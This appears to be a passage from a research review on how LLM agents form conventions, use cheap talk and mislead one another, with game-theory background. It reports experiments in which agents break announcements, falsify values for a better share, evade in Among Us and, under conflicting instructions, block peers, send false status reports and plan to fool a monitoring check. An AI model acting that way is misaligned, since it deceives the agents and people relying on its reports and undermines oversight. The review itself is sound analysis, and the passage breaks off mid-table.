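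The committed agents didn't misreport anything, since no letter was true or false. In a working system, though, a few persistent agents could change what a signal means for everyone. If G and a few allies always write "urgent" for jobs that can wait until tomorrow, the others may start using the word that way too. An agent with a real emergency would then have no word for it.

### Have the models just read about this game?

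The naming game is decades old, so language models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the set-up to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly gave repetition as the best move after a success. The groups may therefore have reproduced a result from their training data.

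Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they asked all believed they were playing against a single partner. If each pair had stuck with its first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. They also argued that agents following a script would not have adopted a committed minority's choice. This argument seems weaker, because a model that has learned about coordination games has also learned to follow its partners when they change. The pull towards M is harder to explain by the text the models were trained on, because textbooks don't recommend M over Q.

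Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gives some reason to doubt that agents' ability to coordinate carries over to unfamiliar situations. In his version of the game, ten of twelve small open models formed conventions, but all agents saw the names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, seven of the eight models he retested still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Part of the original speed came from agents that leaned towards the same name from the start.

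His results also depended on details that should not matter. Agents running on Microsoft's Phi-3 formed a convention in 90 percent of runs when a sentence described their persona, and in none when a table gave the same information. The committed minority needed to overturn a convention varied between models, so a threshold measured on one is little help in predicting another's. It ranged from 20 to 40 percent, except with two models, where even 40 percent, the largest share he tried, was not enough.

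### Whose convention wins in a mixed group?

All these groups consisted of copies of one model, but agents that belong to different owners will often run on different models. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a mixed group in *Who Is the Influencer?*. The group had eight agents each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model had its own meaningless label, and the researchers filled its agents' memories with that label. In each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The agents received no reward for agreeing.

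In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. In Google's Gemma 4 family, it won 78 percent of trials. In groups that mixed three models of similar size from different families, no model clearly dominated.

Their explanation is that stronger models follow the majority of their own memory more consistently. A strong agent that remembers mostly its own label keeps saying it, while a weaker one wavers and spreads other labels. They describe this with an equation in which *x* is a label's share of what the group says and *w* is the strength of the model that brought it:

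growth of a label = *x* × (*w* × *x* − average of *w* × *x* over everything said)

For Gemma 4, the researchers estimated strengths of 3.44 for the large model's label, 3.19 for the medium model's and 2.52 for the small model's. If each label starts with a third of the total, multiplying strength by share gives 1.15 for the large model's label and an average of 1.02 across the three. The large model's label then grows by ⅓ × (1.15 − 1.02), or about 4 percentage points, in the time it takes to renew an agent's memory. The medium model's label gains about 1.6 points and the small model's loses about 6. The equation fits the measured changes moderately well (a correlation of 0.65), but the researchers estimated the strengths from the same runs, so the fit is closer to a description than to an independent test.

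In this game, it does no harm if the other agents adopt the strongest model's label, since any label works as well as another. It could do harm on the cluster, where if the agents on the largest model use "urgent" to mean "today", the others may adopt that meaning even if their own was more useful.

A group may also never settle on one convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents on fixed networks, where each could meet only three neighbours. Networks with tight clusters and few bridges between them kept more competing conventions than evenly connected ones. Longer memories made the clustered groups settle sooner, but on several local conventions. The agents on the bridges did worst, presumably because their neighbours used different conventions. Most choices fitted a simple rule, close to Lewis's account, in which an agent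 picks whatever it expects its partner to pick, based on recent encounters.

### One word, several readings

In a naming game, an agent that guesses wrong loses a few points and the agents try again. Misreading a signal matters more when an agent has to take a risk based on it. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studies this with the Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust. Four agents each broadcast one word and then choose to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and one that hunts stag when anyone else hunts hare gets 0. The word is cheap talk, which means that sending it takes no points from the sender and does not bind the sender to a choice.

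An agent should hunt stag only if it thinks the chance that all three others will do so is above 30 percent. If it judges them independently, it needs to be about 67 percent sure of each. The word "stag" from another agent can supply that confidence, but only if the receiver takes it as a sign of what the sender will do. (Models also disagree about whether an announcement commits the agent that makes it.)

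El Mir and colleagues ran 720 five-round games, 20 for each combination of 12 conditions and three line-ups of models. In some conditions, they limited which words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, the hub saw every agent's word and the others saw only the hub's. Only some groups knew about these limits. The figures show how often all four agents hunted stag in the line-up of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

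| | All words visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told what they can see | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents not told | 100% | 100% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing words did little harm unless the agents knew about them. They suspect that an agent that learns of hidden messages becomes wary of the unseen players' intentions. Similarly, Berdoz and colleagues found that warning agents about possible liars made agreement less likely.

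But the two rows differ in more than the announcement. The agents that knew about the limits also received the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which invites doubt. The other agents' instructions left out the number of players, and their record of earlier rounds left out hidden players' actions. An agent that doesn't know how many players there are has less reason to worry about one it can't see.

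These differences matter, because cooperation was 30 points higher in the bottom row even in the column where all words were visible and nobody missed a message. El Mir and colleagues also ran a plain version that gave the number of players but didn't mention visibility, and those groups cooperated 77 percent of the time. The main difference between this version and the one that reached 100 percent seems to be that the latter left out the player count.

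The extra wording can't explain everything. All groups in the top row received the same question and knew the number of players, yet cooperation fell from 70 percent to 5 percent in the ring and 0 in the star. Awareness of the limits probably contributed a good deal, since the ring didn't lower cooperation in the bottom row. A cleaner test would keep the number of players and the history the same and add only a neutral sentence about who can see what.

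The uninformed groups did well because nobody in them was lying. They trusted players whose words they had never seen, and one player who hunted hare would have left the rest with nothing. Their success therefore doesn't show that designers should hide such limits.

### After a false "stag"

In other games, El Mir and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that always said "stag" and always hunted hare. Group cooperation was zero in these games because it required all four players to hunt stag. The choices of the other three agents are more informative. They chose stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, 43 percent in the second and 38 percent in the fifth. By then stag was a losing choice, because the program had hunted hare in every round.

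The models split into two groups. Mixtral stopped hunting stag for good after the first betrayal, if not before, in all 13 games in which it was not the liar, and DeepSeek did the same in all 19 of its games. Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. The models that stopped earned an average of 2.42 points per round, compared with 0.45 for those that carried on. The higher figure is almost exactly what an agent averages over one failed stag hunt and four hares.

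The written reasoning of Mixtral and Qwen shows that they interpreted the same word in opposite ways. In the second round of one game, Mixtral noted that the liar had said "stag" before and hunted hare, and concluded that its word was worthless. After four rounds of losses in another game, Qwen took the repeated cooperative words as a sign of growing trust. GPT-4o, which played in the other line-ups, sometimes hunted hare before anyone had betrayed it. In one game, all the players had said "stag", but GPT-4o read the differences in capitalisation as possible uncertainty.

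It is less clear how much of this behavior comes from the models themselves. Qwen kept cooperating in every line-up and group size tested. GPT-4o always ended up hunting hare in groups of four, but did so in fewer than half of its games in groups of five and six. The experiment also does not show that continuing to cooperate is a general weakness. If three stag hunters had been enough, the honest agents could have kept cooperating despite the liar, and Mixtral's caution would have lost the group its prize. On the cluster, six agents that keep to a timetable still gain something even if the seventh does not follow it.

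When the liar was less predictable, hunting hare only half the time, the others remained more trusting. They chose stag in 61 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent when the liar always hunted hare. The liar earned 2.64 points per round and the others earned 2.37, but this difference may be due to chance because the margins of error are about three times as large.

### When every agent reads alike

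Agents that share a convention for what a signal means can still all act on it in the same way when they need to act differently. The agents that flooded the job queue with requests did not disagree about what a signal meant, and neither did the agents that gave their code branches the same name.

Anthropic attributes such failures to the similarity between agents. Two agents can differ in their underlying model, the software around it and the information they have received. If all three are the same, the agents tend to make the same choice even when the options are almost unlimited. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, agents had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can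 compile itself.

Suppose the cluster has seven one-hour slots for seven jobs. If the agents reason sensibly but all choose the same slot, they use only one. If each agent picks a slot at random, they use between four and five on average, which is better but still far from a good timetable.

Similar agents are also poor checks on one another. Suppose each of seven agents misreads a log 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 0.3 percent of the time. If they are copies that misread the same logs, the majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single agent.

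Running the agents on different models would make their errors less alike, but it brings back the risk that they read signals differently. Another option is to have the agents keep reading signals the same way but give each one something distinct, such as a name. The rule "take the slot that matches your place in the alphabet" then sends agent A to the first hour and agent G to the seventh, and it works best when every agent interprets it identically. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on such rules, but adds that success depends on their instructions, their motives and how inclined the model is to cooperate. A forum alone may not be enough, since the agents that built so many ray tracers and compilers could already talk to each other.

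The alphabet rule also works only if agents can't choose their own names. Otherwise G could register as "AA" and move up to the second slot.

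## When does a free message carry information if the sender has its own goals?

Agents can agree on what "urgent" means and still have no reason to believe an agent that writes it. Suppose A has booked the link for 14:00 and G asks for a share of that hour. A will give up more if G's job is more urgent, but only G knows how urgent it is. G's request is cheap talk, so G could claim anything. Economists have shown that A can still learn something from the request if the two agents want nearly the same thing and G's vocabulary is small.

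### Why A can believe a vague report but not an exact one

Urgency is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A wants to give G a share of the hour equal to the job's urgency, so for a job with urgency 0.40, A wants to give G 40 percent. G always wants a little more than that, by an amount *b*. If *b* = 0.05, G wants 45 percent for that job. Each agent's loss is the squared difference between the share G gets and the share that agent wanted. This is the standard example of the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

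If A believed exact reports, G would report 0.45 when the urgency was 0.40. A could subtract 0.05 from every report, but then G would report 0.50. Whatever fixed amount A subtracts, G does best by adding that amount plus another 0.05, so A can never rely on exact reports.

Now suppose G can only say "low" or "high", and both agents put the dividing line at 0.4. If A hears "low", its best guess is the middle of the range from 0 to 0.4, so it gives 0.2. If it hears "high", it gives 0.7. At an urgency of exactly 0.4, G wants 0.45, which is equally far from both. At lower urgencies it prefers "low", and at higher ones it prefers "high". G therefore tells the truth out of self-interest, because its only possible exaggeration, saying "high" when urgency is below 0.4, would get it far more than it wants. This is an equilibrium, meaning neither agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

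The line between "low" and "high" can't be at 0.5. If it were, "low" would get G a share of 0.25 and "high" would get it 0.75. An agent with an urgency of 0.48 wants 0.53, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "high" even though its urgency is below the line.

The same reasoning works for more than two messages. Take a cut-off with an interval of width *w* below it and one of width *w*′ above it. The lower message gets G a share *w*/2 below the cut-off, and the upper message gets it *w*′/2 above. An agent exactly at the cut-off wants *b* more than the cut-off, and it is indifferent between the two messages if

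*w*/2 + *b* = *w*′/2 − *b*, or *w*′ = *w* + 4*b*

Each interval must therefore be 4*b* wider than the one below it. G leans towards the upper message at every cut-off, so G will be honest only if that message overshoots by more than the lower one undershoots. With *N* intervals, the extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must be less than 1 to leave room for the first interval. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) gives the same condition.

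For *b* = 0.05, the total is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so G can use at most three. The first interval is (1 − 0.6)/3 wide, or about 0.13.

| Message | Urgency | Share A gives |
|---|---|---|
| "can wait" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "soon" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "urgent" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The word for the most urgent jobs is the least precise and covers more than half of all cases. A real emergency gets the same share as a job of moderate urgency, and G has no credible way to communicate the difference.

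Even with only three words, A's average squared error is 81 percent lower than if it ignored G and always gave half the hour. The benefit shrinks quickly as *b* grows.

| Extra share G wants (*b*) | Most messages G can use | Reduction in A's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none |

Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the sender learns its own urgency, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. G benefits too, because A's mistakes sometimes leave it with much less than it needs. (Their general proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem.)

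But the agents may not reach that equilibrium. If A ignores everything G says, G might as well pick its words at random, and then A is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even if *b* is zero. Neither agent can end it alone, because A would still ignore G if G started telling the truth.

The model also assumes that A knows *b*. On a real cluster, A may not know how much more G wants, and then A can't work out where G would set the boundaries between its messages.

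### Exaggeration without greed

Agents can have a reason to misreport even if none of them wants a larger share. In the model in *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (Pin, 2026), each agent wants its own figure to be close to both the truth and the figures of the agents it is linked to. If all agents are linked to each other, they have the same readings and choose the same figure. A false report would then only move the others' figures away from the sender's.

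Truthful reporting can fail when three agents are linked in a line, A to B and B to C. B hears from both of the others, so it gives A's reading less weight than A itself gives it (1/5 compared with 3/10). A can pull B's figure closer to its own by exaggerating. In Pin's example, A does best by reporting 5/4 of its reading's true distance from normal, so if it reads a load 20 points above normal, it reports 25 points above.

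Pin's formula implies that this lie lowers A's expected loss by only about 0.6 percent, so a slight reluctance to lie would remove the temptation. Still, the result suggests that limiting each agent to a few neighbours, as designers often do to save messages, can weaken honesty. Linking everyone also has a drawback. When agents in Pin's model choose their own links, those with the best readings form closed clubs, which can leave the whole group worse off.

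### When will an agent do what it announced?

Urgency is a fact about G's job, but an announcement such as "I'll take 14:00" describes a plan that G can still change. The announcement's credibility therefore depends on what G would gain by changing the plan.

In the 1980s the economist Joseph Farrell showed how free talk can help agents choose between several equilibria. Suppose F and G are the last to book, only 14:00 and 15:00 are left, and each only wants to avoid the other. G announces that it will take 14:00. If F believes this, F takes 15:00, and G then does best by taking 14:00 as announced. G also has no reason to announce 14:00 if it plans to take 15:00, because the two would collide. F can therefore believe the announcement even though nothing binds G to it.

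Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this can fail even for an equilibrium that both agents prefer. His example applies when F and G can either clean a dataset together or work alone. G's payoff is listed first.

| | F joins | F works alone |
|---|---|---|
| G joins | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| G works alone | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

F and G both do best if they both join. But G wants F to join whatever G plans to do, since F's joining raises G's payoff from 0 to 9 if G joins and from 7 to 8 if G works alone. G will therefore say "I'll join" in either case, and F learns nothing from the message. Joining is F's better choice only if it already thinks G is more than 7/8 likely to join.

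This objection has less force in the Stag Hunt that El Mir and colleagues used, where a false "stag" gains a hare hunter nothing.

Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic in 1996 but suspected that talk would still often help. Much depends on whether G chooses its action before or after it sends the message. If G has already decided to work alone, it has a reason to lie. If it sends the message first and expects F to believe it, joining is its best choice, because joining yields 9 and working alone yields 8. In Gary Charness's 2000 experiment, people coordinated much better when they sent the message before choosing an action than when they chose first. The order matters for language-model agents because they often write out a plan before they send a message.

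*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of conflict in which every type of sender, trustworthy or not, wants the receiver to cooperate. Free messages carry no information in this model, but messages carry some information if their cost differs between types, even by an arbitrarily small amount.

### Should the signal cost something, or only the lie?

Michael Spence explained in 1973 how costs can make a signal credible. Suppose employers can't see ability and offer a wage of 2 to workers they consider able and 1 to the rest. A year of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. If employers treat 1.5 years as proof of ability, getting that much education raises any worker's wage by 1, but it costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able one 1.5. Only the able workers therefore get the education, even if it teaches them nothing.

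The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals use signals such as the peacock's tail in a similar way, because a weak bird could not cope with the handicap. Alan Grafen developed a mathematical model of this idea in 1990 in which such signals are honest at equilibrium.

On the cluster, suppose the early hour is worth 10 points to an agent whose job must run today and 4 to one whose job can wait. If writing "urgent" is free, both agents write it. If the system destroys 5 points' worth of an agent's computing credits each time it writes the word, only the first agent gains by writing it. The others can then believe the word, but the agent with the urgent job loses 5 points each time it tells the truth.

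Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom argued in 2001 that this waste isn't necessary. Honesty requires that liars lose more than they gain, but telling the truth can be free. Their argument covers human speech, which takes almost no effort, though liars may suffer if others find out. On the cluster, sending "urgent" could be free, with a penalty for agents caught exaggerating. If the group catches half of the false claims, any penalty above 8 points will, on average, take more from a liar than the 4 points it stands to gain.

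Penalties require somebody to find out who lied, whereas destroying credits works without any checks. Honest agents would also still lose points when wrongly accused. If one true claim in ten led to a penalty of 9 points, they would lose 0.9 points per claim on average, which is well below 5. Paying credits to someone else instead of destroying them can also remove the reason to exaggerate.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between two older kinds of model, one in which senders can withhold information but not lie, and one in which lying carries no penalty. Suppose that, in the first example, G also loses *k* times the square of the gap between its report and the truth, perhaps because larger lies are easier to detect. If A subtracts a constant from every report, each agent is responding best to the other when G exaggerates by *b*/*k* and A subtracts the same amount.

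With *b* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.5, G adds 0.10 to every report and A subtracts it. All of G's reports are false, yet A learns the exact urgency. G incurs a penalty for exaggerating even though A isn't fooled, but if G alone started reporting honestly, A would still subtract 0.10 and G would get too little. If the scale stops at 1, G runs out of room to exaggerate the most urgent jobs, and their reports bunch together at the top.

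### What language models do with free announcements

All these results describe agents that work out their own advantage correctly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested what language models do when they can announce one action and take another. Five agents played each of six games for ten rounds. A round had three stages:

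1. Each agent wrote a private plan that covered its intended action, what it would announce, and how it would react to the others.
2. The agents announced their actions in turn, and each saw the announcements before its own.
3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent chose its action privately.

Each agent then learned what the others had announced, done and earned. It rated the others' reliability from 1 to 5 and saw those ratings again when it wrote its next plan. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own outcome. Shi and colleagues ran 126 combinations of game, models and speaking order, 20 times each. The figures show how often agents broke their announcements in groups where every agent used the same model.

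| Game | What each agent chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish; all split the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home; going pays only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to catch; too many and the lake collapses | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or leave it to others; someone has to | 29% | 62% | 66% |
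| Public Goods | How many tokens to put in a shared pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | How much effort to make; the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Every model was honest in some cases and dishonest in others. One Claude model, for example, always did what it announced in the Weakest Link game but usually did not in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

The two extremes fit the theory. In the Diner's Dilemma, agents across the three models broke 74 percent of their announcements. An agent in that game wants the others to order cheap dishes whatever it orders itself, so Aumann's objection applies. In the Weakest Link game, agents broke only 13 percent of their announcements. An agent that plans to make little effort gains nothing if the others work harder, so it has no reason to overstate its plans.

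The theory doesn't explain how Llama agents behaved in the Diner's Dilemma, though. They announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each on average, almost the 3 that everyone gets when all order cheap dishes. GPT agents broke their announcements about as often but ordered the expensive dish, and earned 2 points. So the rate of broken announcements doesn't measure how much harm an agent does.

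How often an agent keeps its word doesn't measure how much information its messages carry. Once the others notice that an agent always does the opposite of what it says, its messages are as informative as an honest agent's. An agent that makes the same announcement every time tells the others nothing new, whether or not it keeps its word.

Most of the broken announcements were planned in advance. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the agents that broke one had already named a different action in their private plan. Shi and colleagues include GPT-5.2 in the El Farol game among these cases, but according to their detailed results, only about a third of its broken announcements in that game were planned. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned.

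Shi and colleagues point out that a written plan may not reflect what happens inside the model. The test also asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would tell the others, and asking separately may itself suggest to an agent that the two can differ. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of one-shot games, assigned the agents their announcements. This gave all the models the same opportunities to deviate, but an agent that departs from a promise someone else wrote for it hasn't necessarily lied.

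### More honesty, but not always more cooperation

Some agents became more honest over the ten rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and 6 percent in the second, although the rate later rose to between 12 and 28 percent. They kept ordering the expensive dish, but now they mostly announced that they would.

In the Public Goods game, GPT and Claude agents both broke nearly all their announcements at first, but fewer than one in ten by the end. The payoffs show that by then GPT agents had almost entirely stopped contributing, while Claude agents were contributing about two of their five tokens. Accurate announcements help the other agents plan, but those agents may only learn to expect no contributions.

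Other agents didn't improve. Llama's rate stayed above 80 percent in the Public Goods game, and GPT's rose from 10 to about 33 percent in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

All the groups exchanged announcements, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have acted differently without them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways messages could affect agents, including through their strategic content and simply by adding text. Running the six games with irrelevant messages would help separate these effects.

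### Who loses when models mix?

Shi and colleagues also tested groups in which one or two agents ran on a different model from the rest. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent grouped with four GPT agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The Llama agent did worse when it spoke last, after hearing every other announcement.

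The conference abstract by Shi and colleagues reports gaps of up to 5.00 points. A diner who orders the expensive dish scores exactly that much more than one at the same table who orders the cheap dish, because they share the bill and the expensive dish gives 5 points more enjoyment. The largest average gap in this game was 4.49 points, between one GPT agent that spoke last and the four Llama agents it played with.

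The paper's explanation is that the models interpret announcements differently. Llama treats "I'll order cheap" as a commitment and orders cheap too, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. The early gaps fit this explanation because they appeared before the agents had seen each other act.

Other results fit less well with the idea that Llama treats announcements as binding. Among themselves, Llama agents ordered cheap dishes even though they had all announced expensive ones, so they weren't following announcements there. When one Llama agent sat with four Claude agents and spoke first, Llama's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55 percent of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcements 80 percent of the time. If Llama were the model that treats announcements as binding, the first figure should be higher. But matches can happen by chance, for example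 when Llama announces the expensive dish and the Claude agents would have ordered it anyway.

The difference in payoffs is better established than its cause, because Llama may be more inclined to order cheap dishes. Shi and colleagues could test this by changing only the announcements that Llama sees and checking whether its order changes.

When GPT and Claude agents shared a table, both ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 points. Shi and colleagues report that both models announced the cheap dish at first but were announcing honestly by the fourth round. This fits the results for groups with one GPT agent and four Claude agents, where false announcements averaged 21 and 10 percent over the ten rounds when GPT spoke first. With one Claude agent and four GPT agents, the averages were 44 and 66 percent, too high for both models to have been honest from the fourth round on.

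A large gap in scores doesn't always mean that one model exploits another. In the El Farol game, one Claude agent earned up to 8.5 points more per round than the four Llama agents playing with it. The Llama agents almost always stayed home, which earns no points, so Claude had the bar to itself. They would have earned no more if Claude had stayed home too. The paper's text puts the gaps in this game below 0.40, but its own detailed figures contradict this. On the cluster, a cautious agent that never uses a free hour loses nothing when G takes it, but an agent that gives up its own hour because it believes G loses that hour.

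### Agents that had to invent their own messages

Before language models, researchers studied whether agents could develop a way to communicate by using reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and repeat those that earn rewards. In 2018 Kris Cao and colleagues had pairs of agents divide items that the two agents valued differently. The agents could make formal offers and also send symbols with no fixed meaning. Self-interested agents learned to negotiate through the offers but did not use the symbols effectively. Agents that shared their rewards did learn to use the symbols.

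This suggested that communication might need cooperation. But in 2021, Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues showed that agents with partly conflicting goals could use standard methods to learn to communicate, and that they communicated more when their goals were closer.

Agents that learn to communicate from scratch start out babbling. The sender's first symbols are random, so the receiver learns to ignore them, and the sender then has nothing to gain from using them consistently. Language models don't have to solve this problem first because they start with a shared vocabulary.

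In 2023, Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan tested simple learning programs on the Crawford–Sobel game. The programs had no prior language and no knowledge of the theory. The sender's messages became less informative as its bias grew, and at intermediate levels of bias they carried about as much information as the theory predicts for the best or second-best equilibrium.

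## Do today's AI agents send false signals, and do the others notice?

Theory can predict when a false signal would benefit the sender, but it takes experiments to find out whether language-model agents send one and whether the receivers notice. The answer depends on why an agent might lie. In some experiments, the researchers supply the lies, for example with a script. These can show how receivers cope, but not how often agents would lie on their own. In others, nobody asks for lies, but an agent scores higher or finishes its task sooner if it misleads someone, as in the games where agents planned to break their announcements. These show whether agents take the opportunity. In a few, an agent isn't told to mislead anyone and has nothing to gain from it. If it does so anyway, removing the incentive won't be enough to stop it.

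### Lying for a better share

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made one agent depend on another for all its information. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each of four rounds, a coordinator chose four cells and told only the first drone what they were worth. The first drone reported the cells and their values to the second, which picked one. The first drone then took one of the remaining cells. Both drones had to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

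Over eight runs, the first drone reported 72 of 128 values falsely, or 56 percent. The number of false reports ranged from 6 of 16 in one run to 12 of 16 in another. This is the first round of a run that the paper prints in full:

| Cell | True value | Reported value | Taken by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | nobody |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | nobody |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | second drone |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | first drone |

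An honest report would have sent the second drone to cell 4 and left the first with cell 3. The false report swapped their cells, and the team earned 3 points either way. The same thing happened in the other three rounds of the run. The first drone finished with 8 points and the second with 4, instead of the 4 and 8 they would have earned with honest reports.

Huang and colleagues describe the deception as a trade-off between personal gain and collective performance, but in this run the team lost nothing. The first drone followed its instructions exactly, keeping the team's score at the maximum and then raising its own. A secondary goal like this gives an agent a reason to lie whenever the lie only changes how the team's points are divided, even though the team's score comes first. The false values could still do damage later if someone used them to plan another flight.

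All eight runs used the same goals. In none of them was the team's success the first drone's only goal, so we can't tell how many of the 72 false values were ordinary mistakes. Those in the printed run probably weren't, because all eight steered the second drone towards the poorer cell. We can't infer much about the second drone's judgement from its failure to notice, since it had no map and no other source of information.

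An agent's role can also give it a reason to distort information. In another of their experiments, one agent wrote an accurate technical report on a phone, noting that its 10x digital zoom may reduce clarity. A second agent turned the report into an advertisement and promised that buyers could zoom "without fear of losing quality". A third agent, acting as product manager, reviewed the text and didn't correct it. Agents late in such a chain don't have the original source, so they can't check the text against it.

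### Evasion more often than plain lies

The first drone had to send numbers, so it could only report them truthfully or falsely, but agents that communicate in ordinary sentences have a third option. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied it in a text version of *Among Us*, a game about finding hidden saboteurs. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out all the impostors. The impostors kill crewmates and win once they match the remaining crew in number. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss their suspicions for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

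Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, 100 for each of 11 line-ups. They didn't script any lies, although an impostor that admits its role will lose. The impostors rarely told outright lies and mostly deceived through vague or hedged statements that they could later explain away. Deception became more common under social pressure but wasn't reliably linked to winning.

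Vagueness is a problem for receivers because it gives them nothing to contradict. If G writes that its job "should be out of the way by mid-afternoon, depending on the link", almost any finishing time is consistent with the message. A group that looks only for contradictions would judge G honest. If the group asked for a specific finishing time instead, G would have to give either a true report or a false one that others might be able to check.

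Being vague didn't make the impostors stand out much, either. Nearly everything both sides said was a proposal or request, such as suggesting that everyone check a certain room, and these are neither true nor false. The impostors offered slightly more explanations and denials than the crew did.

The number of meetings and the length of the statements had little effect on who won, but crews that ejected more players won more often. The second result is partly true by definition, because ejecting every impostor is one of the two ways for the crew to win.

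All the players ran on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, so their preference for evasion may come from the model as much as from the game. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the agents' training to be factual conflicted with the pressure to do their task. A model with different training could resolve that conflict differently.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In *Among Us*, the rules make some players deceivers. Agents can also come into conflict because their users want different things. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a machine with a program written in Python. Each copy had to rewrite the program in a different language, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated this 120 times for each model it tested.

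With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, blocked each other's access and disguised what their own programs were doing. Their methods included false status reports. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that another agent's monitoring program would mistake it for that agent's own work and leave it running. The plan exploited a weak check that relied on a program's own report of what it was.

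The outcome of these conflicts depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out or didn't end at all. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed the harmful code, explained their conflicting instructions and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly.

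The 98 percent figure measures how the runs ended, not how honest the agents were during them. In some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force and then gave the others their access back. The experiment shows that agents sometimes send false status reports without being instructed to, but Anthropic doesn't report how often. The three agents were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to guess each other's motives. Agents from different companies might find it harder to reach a truce.

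Agents could mislead each other even when they settled a conflict peacefully. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest that the fastest version of the program would win. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The choice of tests can favour one side in such a contest even if every result is accurate. The losing agents accepted the outcome and gave up on what their own users had asked for.

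### Withholding information for no gain

In these three experiments, an agent could benefit from misleading someone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Ten agents running on the same model had 20 rounds to complete as many tasks as they could. Each task needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents, and a public directory showed who had what. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece, and it kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

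Agents could also alter a value before sending it. A task completed with an altered value brought in half the revenue, and the receiver bore the loss.

The best strategy was to ask for everything needed, send everything requested and submit each task once it was ready. A program that did this completed 204 tasks. To find out why the models completed fewer, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions. In one, the system made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully and the agents decided what to ask for. The figures for six of the eight models show the tasks completed as a share of the program's result.

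| Model | Agents ask and answer | System asks, agents answer | Agents ask, system answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
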